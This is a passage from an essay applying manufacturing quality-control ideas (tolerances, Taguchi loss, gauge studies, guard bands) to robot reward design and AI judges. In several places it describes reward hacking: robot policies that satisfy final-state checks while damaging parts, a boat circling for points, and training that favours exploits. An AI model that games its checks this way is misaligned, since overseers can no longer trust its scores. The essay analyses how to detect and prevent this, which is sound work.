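A check on a robot's final state is like a check on diameters, because very different attempts can give the same result. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, describes the usual form, a true-or-false test called a goal predicate that checks where the objects are at the end. A simulator reports their positions exactly, so the test takes almost no effort to run there, whereas a real robot has to estimate the positions from its sensors.

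Such checks greatly influence research. Most of the reinforcement learning results in the survey come from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with a built-in goal predicate that provides both the training reward and the measure of success. One system, SimpleVLA-RL, started from a single demonstration per task and reached near-perfect performance with a simulator's success check as its only reward. A high score shows that the objects ended up in the right places, but not how hard the robot pushed them. Wan and colleagues add that researchers report the check's error rate far less often than the policy's success rate.

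They also warn that a run can satisfy the final check exactly and still fail the task, and that training will favor such runs. According to the survey, experiments have so far shown this with language-model verifiers for reasoning tasks but not with robot policies. That seems a little too cautious, because the block-flipping arm was a robot policy that exploited a check on an object's position, although that check was not a pass/fail verdict at the end.

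A final check can miss defects that are still present when the robot stops, such as a crushed seal, which a better measurement of the joint could find. It can also miss failures that leave no trace in the joint. If the arm swings past a technician's head at full speed and then presses the shaft perfectly, only a record of the arm's whole path can reveal the swing.

The difference is easy to write down. Let d(t) be the depth of the shaft at time t, F(t) the pressing force, and T the end of the attempt. A final-state check and a whole-path check might be

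$$24.8 \le d(T) \le 25.2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F(t) \le 400 \ \text{ for every } t \le T$$

with depth in millimetres and force in newtons. SafeManip, one of the systems in the survey, checks rules about the order and timing of events in simulated robot runs. For the shaft, such a rule could be that the gripper must not let go before the shaft reaches the shoulder of the bore. The output includes when a violation began and how long it lasted. SafeManip reads the simulator's internal state, and its developers left the sensing that real hardware would need for later work.

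Path checks don't replace the final check. Wan and colleagues describe RINSE, a system that scores the smoothness of a robot's movements, and point out that a smooth run can fail its task while a jerky one succeeds. Smoothness and success are separate properties, roughly as a part's roundness and size are.

### The robot's criterion, before and after

A first criterion for the robot might be that *the attempt succeeds if the shaft is 25 mm deep at the end.* The robot can satisfy this by slamming the shaft in and crushing the seal, or by holding down a shaft that will spring back once the gripper opens. It can also pass after inserting the shaft into the wrong housing or knocking over the finished joint on the next fixture.

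A fuller version adds the missing requirements, along with the moment at which each one applies. The numbers are only illustrative.

| Requirement | When it applies | What the first version allowed |
|---|---|---|
| End of the shaft 25.0 ± 0.2 mm below the machined face of the housing | Five seconds after the gripper lets go | A shaft that springs back, or a misplaced housing |
| Shaft within 0.1° of the bore's axis | Five seconds after the gripper lets go | A shaft jammed at an angle |
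| Pressing force at most 400 N, sideways force at most 40 N | Throughout the press | Hammering and levering |
| Arm touches only the shaft, its tray, the housing and the fixture | Throughout the attempt | Damage to neighbouring joints |
| Arm can always stop before a person comes within its reach | Throughout the attempt | Near misses |
| Joint holds air pressure for ten seconds | After the press | A folded lip, or a scratch that leaks |

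The requirement about people has some experimental support. Wan and colleagues report that Thumm and Althoff trained a simulated robot arm alongside recorded human movements, with a safety layer that blocked any action unless the arm could stop in time. The layer also improved the learned policy, because dangerous collisions no longer ended training attempts early. But the layer filtered the robot's actions and wasn't part of its reward, so the result doesn't show that adding the same requirement to a reward would work as well.

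The requirements in the table limit harm without prescribing how the robot presses the shaft in. Requiring the shaft to go down in one continuous stroke would go too far, because it would penalize a robot that detects the seal catching, backs off and realigns the shaft, as a careful fitter would.

### Requirements that nobody listed

The table omits some kinds of damage, such as grease wiped off the seal, or a shaft that the gripper has magnetized so that it collects metal dust. Anyone who writes such a list will leave something out, and training may produce behavior that exploits the omission.

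The best answer to this is a functional test, which makes the item do all or part of its job instead of measuring its properties one by one. The go gauge, for example, stops shafts that are lobed, bowed or burred on one edge, even if its maker never thought of lobes. Similarly, the leak test in the table can expose a folded lip, a cracked housing or a hair across the seal, as long as the fault lets enough air through.

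A functional test covers failures of the function it tests, including ones nobody listed, but it doesn't cover other kinds of harm, as heparin's old clotting test showed. For the robot, a leak test can replace a long list of seal faults, but not the limits on what the arm touches.

The Challenger's booster joints also had a functional test, in which technicians pressurized the space between each joint's two O-rings to check for leaks. When the Commission's investigators put metal slivers 0.001 to 0.003 inches thick against an O-ring, the seal still passed the check at 50 pounds per square inch. Their tests under moving conditions were incomplete, and the Commission could not rule out that a joint with such a sliver would leak once it flexed in use.

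The leak check could also damage the joint it tested. Engineers worried that putty inside the joint might hide a leak, so they raised the pressure to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch. O-ring problems appeared in these joints on 14% of the seven flights checked at the lowest pressure, on neither of the two checked at 100, and on 56% of the fifteen checked at 200. The Commission explained that higher pressure was more likely to blow holes in the putty, which gave hot gas a path to the O-ring. Feynman called the leak test part of the reason the seals failed. The sample is small, and because the higher pressures came later in the programme, other changes may have contributed.

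Someone who adds a leak test to the robot's criterion can look for both problems by running a few joints, some tested and some untested, for the full 2,000 hours. If joints that passed the test leak, the test misses something. If the tested joints leak more often than the untested ones, the test itself may be harming the seal.

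## Choosing between pass/fail limits and graded scores

A written requirement still needs a rule for judging measurements. If the limit on pressing force is 400 newtons, a press that peaks at 399 passes and one that peaks at 401 fails, although they affect the seal almost identically. A gentle press at 250 newtons gets the same result as the one at 399. A graded score would rank all three, which changes the incentives for a supplier or a policy.

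### What a limit makes worth doing

In *Quality Engineering Using Robust Design*, Phadke (1989) describes a maker of copper telephone wire whose customer had set an upper limit on resistance per mile. When the limit was set, the wire varied so much that the maker had to aim well below it. Better machinery later made the wire more uniform, so the maker drew it thinner to save copper. The average resistance rose close to the limit, but the wire still passed. Telephone users complained about weak signals, and the remedies, such as extra repeaters, cost far more than the maker had saved on copper. Phadke gives no names or figures, so the story is more useful as an illustration of the incentive than as evidence.

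The same thing can happen in training, because a pass/fail limit encourages accuracy only while inaccuracy still causes failures. Suppose the reward is 1 if the shaft ends up 25.0 ± 0.2 mm deep and 0 otherwise. Early on, the depth varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and the robot does best by aiming for 25.0 mm, which passes 95% of the time. Once practice has cut the standard deviation to 0.01 mm, aiming for 24.83 mm passes 99.9% of the time. If stopping short also saves a fraction of a second and the reward favours speed, the robot will learn to stop short.

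### Taguchi's loss

Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese telephone engineer who developed his methods in the 1950s and 1960s, proposed charging for every departure from the target:

$$L(y) = k(y-m)^2$$

Here y is the measured value, m is the target, and k converts the squared distance between them into money. *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, by Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues, gives the example of a resistor specified as 5 ± 0.10 ohms that causes a loss of $0.30 at either limit, so k is $30 per square ohm. Resistors of 5.099 and 5.101 ohms then cause losses of 29.4 and 30.6 cents, whereas a pass/fail limit accepts the first and rejects the second.

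Any smooth loss that is lowest at the target looks like a parabola close to it, which justifies squaring the deviation. *Taguchi Analysis*, a chapter on the website of Purdue University's statistics department, mentions this justification in passing. Further from the target, the parabola may be badly wrong. If a shaft either fits its bore or doesn't, the loss jumps at the point where it stops fitting, and a pass/fail limit describes that better. Phadke also allows a different k on each side of the target, which would suit a seal that leaks when it is slightly loose but only wears faster when it is slightly tight.

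To find the average loss, split each deviation into the item's distance from the process mean μ and the mean's distance from the target. After squaring and averaging, the cross term vanishes, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[L] = k\left[\sigma^2 + (\mu - m)^2\right]$$

where σ is the standard deviation. Being consistently off target therefore costs money, and so does varying around the target.

For example, two suppliers might both make shafts centred on the target, with a tolerance of ±Δ. The first supplier's shafts are spread evenly across the tolerance, so σ² = Δ²/3. The second's follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of Δ/3, so σ² = Δ²/9. The first supplier's shafts therefore cause three times the average loss. If a shaft at the limit costs its user $18, the averages are $6 and $2. But the first supplier has no rejects, while 0.27% of the second's shafts are out of tolerance, so a buyer who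 counts only rejects would choose the worse supplier.

The dollar amounts are less reliable than the ranking. In another example, Maghsoodloo and colleagues compare two suppliers' cables, all of which meet the minimum strength. They calculate loss as k/y², where y is strength, because stronger is better, and get average losses of $3,855 and $2,701 per cable. But they set k by assigning a cable exactly at the minimum strength a loss of $5,000, their figure for a failure in the field, as if every such cable would break. Phadke sets k more carefully, using the value of y at which the product would fail in half of its applications.

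### The Sony televisions

Textbooks usually support Taguchi's argument with a comparison of two Sony factories. In Phadke's version, American consumers in the late 1970s preferred Sony televisions made in Japan to those made in the United States, although both factories used the same design and tolerances. The colour density of the Japanese sets followed a bell curve centred on the target, with about 0.3% outside the tolerance. The American sets were spread roughly evenly across the tolerance, with virtually none outside it. The losses from these two distributions differ by a factor of three.

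Phadke credits the story to the Japanese newspaper *The Asahi* of 17 April 1979. There is little other sourcing for it. Daniels (1999), in *"Famous" Mythological(?) Studies*, asked an online discussion group whether this story and a similar one about Ford and Mazda were myths. Jay Warner, a consultant, replied that the Sony story was true and pointed to the same issue of the newspaper, but had never found the original article or a translation. Warner's version also differs from Phadke's in having a lopsided tolerance and a loss ratio of about 12. *Robust Design*, a set of lecture notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, dates the events to the 1980s and cites no source.

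Even if the newspaper reported the figures correctly, two factories can differ in many ways besides colour density, so the comparison doesn't show that the spread caused the preference. The factor of three follows from the formula, so it doesn't depend on the story. But the story is weak evidence for the claim it was meant to support, that customers notice differences within the tolerance.

### Capability indices

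Buyers often ask for a single number that compares a process's spread with the tolerance. NIST's *What is Process Capability?* defines the two most common ones, where USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits:

$$C_p = \frac{USL - LSL}{6\sigma} \qquad C_{pk} = \min\left[\frac{USL-\mu}{3\sigma},\ \frac{\mu-LSL}{3\sigma}\right]$$

Cp does not depend on where the process is centred, whereas Cpk uses the distance from the mean to the nearer limit. In NIST's example, the limits are 8 and 20, the standard deviation is 2 and the mean is 16. Cp is 1.0, which would be just adequate for a centred process, but Cpk is 0.67. For a centred bell curve, a Cp of 1.0 means 2,700 rejects per million, and a Cp of 1.33 means 64 per million.

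A supplier can make these indices look better than the process deserves in several ways:

- **Leaving out drift.** JMP's *Capability Indices for Normal Distributions*, a page from the manual of a statistics program, offers two estimates of σ, one from variation within small groups of parts and one from all the parts together. Suppose shafts made within the same hour vary by 0.008 mm, while the hourly averages wander by 0.012 mm as the tool wears and someone resets it. With a tolerance of ±0.05 mm, Cp is 2.1 within the hour and 1.2 overall.
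- **Picking the best sample.** With 25 parts and a measured Cpk of 1.33, NIST's approximate formula gives a 95% interval from 0.93 to 1.73. A supplier whose true value is 1.33 can measure five such samples, report the best, and typically show nearly 1.6. NIST recommends at least 100 parts for a capability study.
- **Assuming a bell curve.** The reject rates depend on it. If a machine makes excellent shafts but gouges one in a thousand, a sample of 100 will probably contain no gouged shaft, and the index will suggest a reject rate far below the real one.

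Cpk can also mislead buyers when the supplier isn't gaming it. Suppose the tolerance is 30.00 ± 0.05 mm and a supplier's shafts average 30.03 mm with a standard deviation of 0.005 mm. Cpk is 1.33, which many buyers would accept, yet nearly every shaft is noticeably larger than the target, the same problem as in the telephone wire example. NIST also lists an index called Cpm, which replaces σ in Cp with the square root of σ² + (μ − T)², where T is the target. The quantity under the root is Taguchi's expected loss without the constant k. Cpm for these shafts is only 0.55, so a buyer who cares about the target should ask for Cpm.

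### Readings that pile up at the limit

A hard limit can also distort the records. If the limit is 30.050 mm and a shaft measures 30.052 mm, an inspector may write down 30.050 to avoid scrapping a day's work over such a small difference. Quality engineers call this flinching. It shows up in a chart of the readings as a spike just inside the limit and a gap just outside it.

A spike doesn't prove that anyone altered a reading, though. A machinist who regrinds oversized shafts and stops as soon as each one passes will produce real diameters that cluster just under the limit. A second inspector can check whether the readings were altered by remeasuring some of the shafts without knowing the first results. If the sizes are real, the criterion is at fault because it gave the machinist no reason to keep grinding. Measurement error still makes any value so close to a limit doubtful, which is one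 reason buyers use guard bands.

People who label videos of robot attempts as successes or failures might also flinch, marking borderline failures as successes, especially if a failure means more work for them. This is a guess by analogy, but it is easy to check in the same way, by having someone else relabel the borderline videos.

### When small deviations add up

Parts that pass one by one can fail together. Suppose five parts, stacked end to end, determine where the shaft stops, and each has a tolerance of ±0.10 mm on its length. In the worst case, all five are at the same limit and the stack is off by 0.50 mm. That is very unlikely if the errors are independent and centred on zero, because variances then add and the tolerances combine as the root of the sum of their squares:

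$$\sqrt{5 \times 0.10^2} \approx 0.22\ \text{mm}$$

A designer who needs the stack to be within ±0.25 mm can therefore keep ±0.10 mm on each part. Guarding against the worst case would require ±0.05 mm, and parts that precise cost more to make.

But a supplier may have a reason to make every part slightly long, because a part that is too long can be ground down, while one that is too short is scrap. If every part is 0.08 mm over its target length, they all conform but the stack is 0.40 mm too long. The calculation can also fail when part lengths are centred on the target but spread evenly across the tolerance. About one stack in twelve is then off by more than 0.22 mm, compared with one in 370 when lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of a third of the tolerance.

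The assumption of independence is especially doubtful for a trained robot. One policy makes all five moves in an assembly, and if stopping slightly early saves time on one move, it probably saves time on the others. Tolerances on the separate moves won't reveal this shared error. The engineer can measure the finished stack instead, or limit the average error as well as each individual error. Keeping the average within ±0.02 mm for each part limits the shared error's contribution to the five-part stack to 0.10 mm.

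### Summed and gated rewards

Errors add up because nobody has limited the total. A weighted sum of scores creates a different problem, because a surplus on one term can pay for failure on another. Suppose the robot's reward is

$$R = 0.4 \times \text{depth} + 0.4 \times \text{speed} + 0.2 \times \text{seal}$$

with each term scored from 0 to 1. The "seal" term comes from an inspection after the press.

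| Way of pressing | Depth | Speed | Seal | Weighted sum | Gated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Fast | 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0 |

The weighted sum is higher for the fast press, even though it ruins the seal. The gated score uses the same sum but gives zero to any attempt with a seal score below 0.9, so speed can no longer make up for a damaged seal.

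Raising the weight on the seal would also reverse the ranking here. The fast press gains 0.5 on speed and loses 0.8 on the seal, so any seal weight above 0.25 is enough if the other weights stay the same. But to choose a safe weight, the engineer has to know the worst tradeoff available to the robot, and training is meant to find tradeoffs that nobody thought of. If a term has no upper bound, such as the number of joints pressed per hour, no fixed weight is safe. The boat that kept circling to hit the same targets was scored on an unbounded term of this kind.

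Quality control mostly uses hard requirements. A shaft that is too wide fails even if its surface is unusually smooth. The case for using hard requirements in rewards rests on arithmetic and analogy. A direct test would be to train one policy on the sum and another on the gated score, with the same sensors and number of attempts, and then run joints made by each for 2,000 hours.

### Scores that say how nearly an attempt failed

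A gate loses information because it gives the same zero to an attempt that barely ruined the seal and one that crushed it. Temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when, allows graded scores instead. Programs that check robots' paths against such rules often compute what Wan and colleagues call a satisfaction margin. The margin is positive if the path obeys the rule and negative if the path breaks it, and its size is the distance from the boundary. In their example, a gripper must close within 0.25 m of the table, so closing at 0.1 m gives a positive margin and closing at 0.3 m gives a negative one.

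When several requirements must all hold, the usual rule takes the smallest margin. For the depth and force limits, with each margin divided by its own limit so that millimetres and newtons are comparable, this gives

$$\rho = \min\left[\frac{0.2 - |d(T) - 25|}{0.2},\ \ \min_{t \le T}\frac{400 - F(t)}{400}\right]$$

where d(T) is the final depth in millimetres and F(t) the force at time t. If the shaft ends up at 25.1 mm and the force peaks at 340 newtons, the margins are 0.5 and 0.15, so the score is 0.15. Perfecting the depth wouldn't raise it at all. Only a lower peak force would. Cpk works the same way, since it takes the worse of two distances and a surplus on one side can't make up for a shortage on the other.

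Scoring by margin can reward behavior that the rule doesn't require. Wan and colleagues note that a gripper closing at 0.05 m scores higher than one closing at 0.2 m, because it leaves more room below the 0.25 m limit. A policy trained on the margin would therefore be rewarded for moving ever closer to the table. To avoid this, an engineer can cap the margin so that all margins above a comfortable size score the same.

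### More to exploit, or too little to learn from

The main argument against graded scores is that they reward partial progress toward an exploit. In the earlier example, folding the seal lip slightly improves the force curve. This earns nothing extra under a pass/fail check that sound joints already pass, but with a graded score, a slight fold scores a little better than none and a bigger fold scores better still, so training can reach the exploit in small steps.

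Wan and colleagues find a related pattern across the verifiers in their survey, in which a high score is less informative about the task as verdicts become easier to produce, earlier and more frequent. This is only indirect support, because their comparison runs from human judges through coded rules to learned models and signals inside the policy, so it mixes the form of the score with its source. For example, a person's careful grade can be more informative than a badly designed pass/fail check in code.

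Small steps also help a robot learn the right technique. If an untrained robot succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and the reward is pass/fail, about 90% of batches of 100 attempts contain no success. All the scores in such a batch are zero, and the algorithm has nothing to prefer. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, measured how much a graded reward helps. They trained a classifier to tell the situations and actions in past successes from those in past failures. If f is its estimate that a given step belongs to a success, the reward for that step is

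$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \lambda\, \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{f}{1-f}\right)$$

where the outcome reward is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, λ sets the weight of the added term, and "clip" keeps that term within fixed bounds. Fine-tuning a large pretrained robot policy went about twice as fast as with the outcome reward alone. In many cases on real robots, training worked where the outcome reward alone had failed.

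Tsao and colleagues also prove that if the same action in the same situation always has the same result, any policy that maximizes the reward with the added term also maximizes the original reward. The proof uses exact counts of past steps instead of a classifier, and real robots are less predictable than it requires. Even where the proof holds, the added term doesn't correct flaws in the outcome check. If that check passes joints with folded seals, the classifier will count the steps that lead to a fold as steps towards success, and the robot may learn to fold seals sooner.

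An engineer can combine pass/fail limits with graded scores by scoring every failed attempt between −1 and 0, according to how badly it failed, and every passing attempt between 0 and 1, according to its quality. No failure can then outscore a pass, but the policy can still learn from its failures early in training. The engineer can also use pass/fail checks to decide whether to accept the finished policy, regardless of the score used in training.

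Neither this arrangement nor a gate prevents high scores on some attempts from offsetting failures on others, because training maximizes the average score. Suppose a cautious policy always passes with a quality of 0.6, while a reckless one scores 1.0 on nine attempts out of ten and ruins the seal on the tenth, for a score of −0.5. The reckless policy averages 0.85, so training favors it. To reverse that, a failure would have to score below −3, and lower still if the reckless policy failed less often. The alternative is to limit the failure rate separately, as buyers do when they reject a lot for its defects, however good the other items are.

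## Allowing for measurement error

An inspector checks a shaft against a limit using a measurement, which may differ from the shaft's true size. Suppose the upper limit is 30.05 mm and the measurement error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm. A shaft that is truly 30.06 mm is too large, but 16% of the time it measures 30.05 mm or less and passes. A good shaft of 30.04 mm fails equally often.

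### How a gauge study divides the error

Bias is the difference between a part's average reading and its true value. Repeatability is the scatter when one operator measures the same part repeatedly with the same gauge, and reproducibility is the variation between operators. For a robot's verifier, the "operators" might be cameras, people labelling videos or AI models.

A gauge study, also known as gauge R&R, measures repeatability and reproducibility. As JMP describes it, someone draws a random sample of parts from across the whole range of sizes, and several randomly chosen operators measure each part several times. With ten shafts, three operators and three repeats, that makes 90 readings. The spread among one operator's three readings of one shaft comes from repeatability alone. Because everyone measures the same shafts, differences between the operators' overall averages come mostly from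 the operators. Sometimes an operator reads high only on certain shafts, such as rough ones, which is an interaction between part and operator. The variances add up:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{reading}} = \sigma^2_{\text{part}} + \underbrace{\sigma^2_{\text{operator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{part×operator}} + \sigma^2_{\text{repeat}}}_{\sigma^2_{\text{gauge}}}$$

The usual summary is the gauge's standard deviation as a percentage of the total:

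$$\%\text{GRR} = 100 \times \frac{\sigma_{\text{gauge}}}{\sigma_{\text{reading}}}$$

The car industry's rule of thumb is that a gauge below 10% is good, one between 10% and 30% may do for some purposes, and one above 30% is unacceptable.

Suppose the study gives standard deviations of 0.006 mm for repeats, 0.008 mm for operators and 0.024 mm for the shafts themselves, with no interaction. The gauge's standard deviation is then √(0.006² + 0.008²) = 0.010 mm, the figure assumed above. The total is 0.026 mm, so the gauge scores 38% and fails. Many engineers also compare six gauge standard deviations with the width of the tolerance. For a tolerance of 30.00 ± 0.05 mm, that gives an even worse score of 60%.

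Knowing where the error comes from helps in choosing a remedy. If one operator averages four measurements of a shaft, the repeat error halves, but the total error only falls from 0.010 to 0.0085 mm. Even a thousand readings by that operator leave an error of 0.008 mm. Four operators measuring once each reduce the total error to 0.005 mm.

A gauge study doesn't reveal a bias that all the operators share. If they use the same micrometer and it reads 0.02 mm low, their readings will agree but all be too low. 1factory's *Gage R&R (Repeatability & Reproducibility)*, a vendor's guide, therefore advises making sure that a gauge is unbiased before the study begins, and describes calibrating it against a block of known length.

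### Who bears the doubt

The simplest decision rule is to accept every item whose reading is within the tolerance. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM, 2012) also calls this rule "shared risk" because the supplier and buyer both bear the consequences of wrong decisions. When a reading is right at the limit, accepting and rejecting the item each have about a 50% chance of being wrong.

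The alternative is a guard band, which moves the acceptance limit inside the tolerance. Under ISO 14253-1's default rule, which applies unless the supplier and buyer agree otherwise, measurement uncertainty counts against whoever is making the measurement. A supplier who wants to prove that a shaft conforms must show at least a 95% probability that it does. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve, the reading must be at least 1.65 standard deviations inside the limit, which in the example means no more than 30.0335 mm. A buyer who wants to prove that the shaft doesn't conform needs a reading of at least 30.0665 mm.

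A reading between those two values can't prove that a part is good or that it is bad. ISO points out that this can leave a reseller unable to show the customer that a part is good or to show the supplier that it is bad. The rule does give the supplier a reason to measure more accurately. With a gauge that has half the error, the acceptance limit rises to about 30.042 mm and the supplier scraps fewer good shafts.

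Many people still use an older guard band of two standard deviations. It was ISO's default until the current edition of its standard, published in 2017, and JCGM's guide still describes it. It puts the acceptance limit at 30.03 mm, so a shaft of exactly 30.05 mm passes 2.3% of the time, compared with 5% under the newer rule. ISO narrowed the guard band because the old one usually gave more than the intended 95% assurance, which raised production costs unnecessarily.

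A guard band can also lie outside the limit, to protect whoever is accused. In an example from JCGM, police use a radar with a standard uncertainty of 2% on a road with a limit of 100 km/h. To be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, they should issue a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

An engineer who wants to show that a robot works is in the supplier's position, so measurement uncertainty should count against the engineer. If the limit on pressing force is 400 newtons and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 10 newtons, only presses that read 383.5 newtons or less should count as successes. The comparison with a supplier is an analogy, but the arithmetic applies to any sensor with random errors of this kind.

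### What the guard band costs

A guard band also rejects good parts. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 shafts with an average diameter of 30.00 mm and the standard deviation of 0.024 mm from the gauge study. About 186 of them are truly larger than 30.05 mm. Counting only the upper limit, the results are roughly as follows:

| Largest reading accepted | Oversized shafts accepted | Good shafts rejected |
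|---|---|---|
| 30.05 mm (no guard band) | 47 | 130 |
| 30.0335 mm (1.65 standard deviations) | 3 | 800 |
| 30.03 mm (2 standard deviations) | 1 | 1,060 |

Moving the limit from 30.05 to 30.03 mm keeps out about 46 more oversized shafts but scraps about 930 more good ones, or about 20 good shafts for each oversized one. The tighter limit is worth it if a leak would wreck an expensive machine, but not if a leak only means replacing a cheap seal. In JCGM's similar example with precision resistors, a much narrower guard band cuts the share of bad resistors among those shipped from 10% to 1%, but seven of every 16 resistors the supplier rejects are good.

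These results depend on the sizes of the shafts the supplier makes. If every shaft were 30.051 mm, fewer than 2% would pass with an acceptance limit of 30.03 mm, but all of those would be oversized. A guard band limits the chance that any particular bad shaft passes, but most of the accepted shafts could still be bad, especially if the supplier has a reason to work close to the limit.

### Choosing the best score selects for error

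So far, each shaft has been measured once, and nobody has chosen among readings. Now suppose an engineer trains 100 policies that all press the shaft correctly 80% of the time, tests each on 50 presses and keeps the one with the best result. That policy will typically score about 93%, but only by luck, so it will average 80% if the engineer tests it again.

In general, the highest of 100 readings of equal items lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the truth. For the best of *K* items, the expected exaggeration is

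$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\ldots,Z_K)] \times \sigma$$

where each Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve and σ is the standard deviation of the error. The first factor is about 1.5 for ten items, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand.

If the items really differ, only part of the winner's lead is measurement error. In the gauge study, differences between the shafts account for 85% of the variance in the readings, so shafts that read 0.050 mm above the mean are actually about 0.043 mm above it on average. That percentage falls as the items become more alike. Policies saved late in training may differ very little, so the one with the best score may lead mostly because of measurement error.

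*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the same formula to Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models based on people's votes. Earlier research found that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 there before launch and only the best score became public. Using data from 4,676 of the site's matches, Messing estimates that picking the best of 27 variants adds about 56 points to a model's rating if one AI judge with one prompt decides the matches. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduces this to 32 points.

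A guard band can deal with this kind of selection if it is wide enough. Suppose a supplier offers 100 shafts of exactly 30.05 mm. With the limit at 30.03 mm, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. Reducing that chance to 5% requires a guard band of 3.3 standard deviations, which puts the limit at 30.017 mm. For a million shafts, the band must be 5.3 standard deviations, which puts the limit below 30.00 mm and would fail more than half of the machine's ordinary output. The band widens slowly as the number of shafts grows because large errors are rare in a bell curve.

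Measuring the winners again usually takes less effort. Errors in the new measurements didn't affect which candidates won, so they are as likely to lower a score as to raise it.

### Why a blind spot is different

The three-lobed shafts measure 30.00 mm across in every direction but are too big for their bore. A gauge study of them would still show excellent repeatability and reproducibility, and taking more readings would only make the operators more confident in the mistaken conclusion that the shafts fit.

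A guard band doesn't help either. A shaft that reads 30.00 mm still passes if the limit is lowered from 30.05 to 30.03 mm, and a limit low enough to reject it would also reject about half of the sound shafts. The problem is worse with the folded seals, which score higher than every sound joint, so raising the pass mark would reject all the sound joints before any folded ones.

Guard bands work against random error because large errors are rare, and the wider the band, the rarer the errors that exceed it. But a blind spot produces the same large error every time the same kind of item comes up, even if such errors are rare among ordinary items.

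Some systematic errors are easier to find and correct than blind spots. With the micrometer that reads 0.02 mm low, a 30.06 mm shaft reads 30.04 mm on average and passes the 30.05 mm limit 84% of the time. Averaging 100 readings makes the decision worse, because the shaft then passes almost every time. But the operator can find the offset by measuring a block of known length, then add 0.02 mm to each reading. JCGM's rules assume that measurements have already been corrected for every recognized systematic effect. A blind spot hasn't been recognized yet, and measuring ordinary shafts or blocks won't reveal it because it affects only unusual items.

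The difference matters even more in training. If random noise raises the scores of some presses and lowers those of others, its effect on any way of pressing nearly cancels out over thousands of attempts. A folded lip that causes a false sensor reading is wrongly rewarded on every attempt, so more training strengthens the tendency to fold the lip.

### Gauge studies of AI judges

Researchers have recently begun to run gauge studies on AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other AI systems. The graded answers or systems take the place of the parts, and the judges that of the operators. These studies provide direct evidence about AI judges of text, but only indirect evidence about a robot's verifier.

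*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured repeatability by having two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, score the same answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between repeats made up 44.7% of the variance in the scores. Error was about 23% of the variance for the better judge and 42% for the worse one. The car industry's thresholds use standard deviations, on which basis the two judges' figures are about 48% and 65%, well above the 30% at which a gauge becomes unacceptable. Both models are now old, and the percentages also depend on how much the answers differed in quality.

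Reproducibility was the bigger problem when Messing looked at safety ratings. Three AI judges rated 141 responses, using five versions of the prompt and eight repeats. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall share of safe responses, and judges' disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. Repeats and prompt wording each accounted for less than 0.5%. Single verdicts were still noisy. Averaging so many of them nearly cancels that noise, but it doesn't remove the effect of a judge who is consistently strict.

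A much larger study by Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, used 42 AI systems, nine judges and three repeats, for about 350,000 judgments in all. Anand wanted to know how reliably the scores separate better systems from worse ones. Reliability here is the share of the variance in the systems' final scores that comes from real differences between them. With a single judge, it can't exceed

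$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

however many questions the systems answer. Here σₛ² is the variance between systems, and σₛⱼ² is the variance from judges favouring particular systems. The second term doesn't shrink with more questions, just as a thousand readings by one operator still leave that operator's error of 0.008 mm.

On a widely used set of questions called MT-Bench, this ceiling rounded to 0.80 for current judges, just short of the conventional target of 0.8. Reaching the target with 30 questions took five judges. When Anand included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate, the ceiling fell to 0.60 and the number of judges needed rose to 25. A reliability figure therefore means little without a list of the judges.

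Better instructions helped more than extra judges. Replacing a general scoring guide with MT-Bench's own instructions, wider scale and model answers cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. In a smaller test, Anand asked judges which of two answers was better instead of asking for a score, and the ceiling for one judge rose to 0.99. But judges then favored the answer shown first, which raised a system's win rate by 8.6 percentage points. Showing each pair in both orders balances this out.

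Gauge studies of AI judges can also go wrong in ways that would be unusual in a machine shop. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeats were identical to the original because the service that passed requests to the judges had stored the first answer and sent it back. These copies made the judges look perfectly repeatable.

Without such copying, even identical requests can get different answers. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, fixed their pass marks before testing an AI judge. The judge's repeated rankings had to correlate at 0.90 but reached only 0.40. In a second test, which phrased the request differently, rankings from identical requests a day apart agreed at 0.78, below the required 0.99. Later tests found almost the same agreement within a day as between days, so the delay wasn't the cause. The low figures are partly due to an unusually hard task, in which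 the candidates' scores differed by far less than the noise.

Averages can also hide disagreements. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) examined an AI model's rulings on submissions under several judging methods and software set-ups. It found that the combination of method and set-up explained 0.0% of the variance in the average scores but clearly affected which submissions the model ruled for. Anyone who uses a verifier to accept or reject single joints should therefore compare the individual verdicts as well as the averages.

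AI judges can also make the same mistakes as one another. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) adapts the gauge study to panels of 5 to 17 judges that decide by majority vote. On five sets of test items, the majority was wrong 19% to 37% of the time. The paper combines three warning signs into a risk score for each verdict: an undecided panel, judges whose confidence doesn't fit the rest of the panel's, and sensitivity to changes such as swapping the order of the answers.

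The score is useful. On multiple-choice questions, the panel's error rate was 23% overall but 6% in the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk. Across the five sets, though, 6% to 24% of the verdicts in the lowest-risk half were wrong, although some of these "errors" were disagreements with human voters, who also make mistakes. Ba and colleagues warn that judges with similar training may agree for the same wrong reason. Detecting such errors requires items whose correct verdict is known independently, because agreement on a wrong verdict looks the same as agreement on a correct one.

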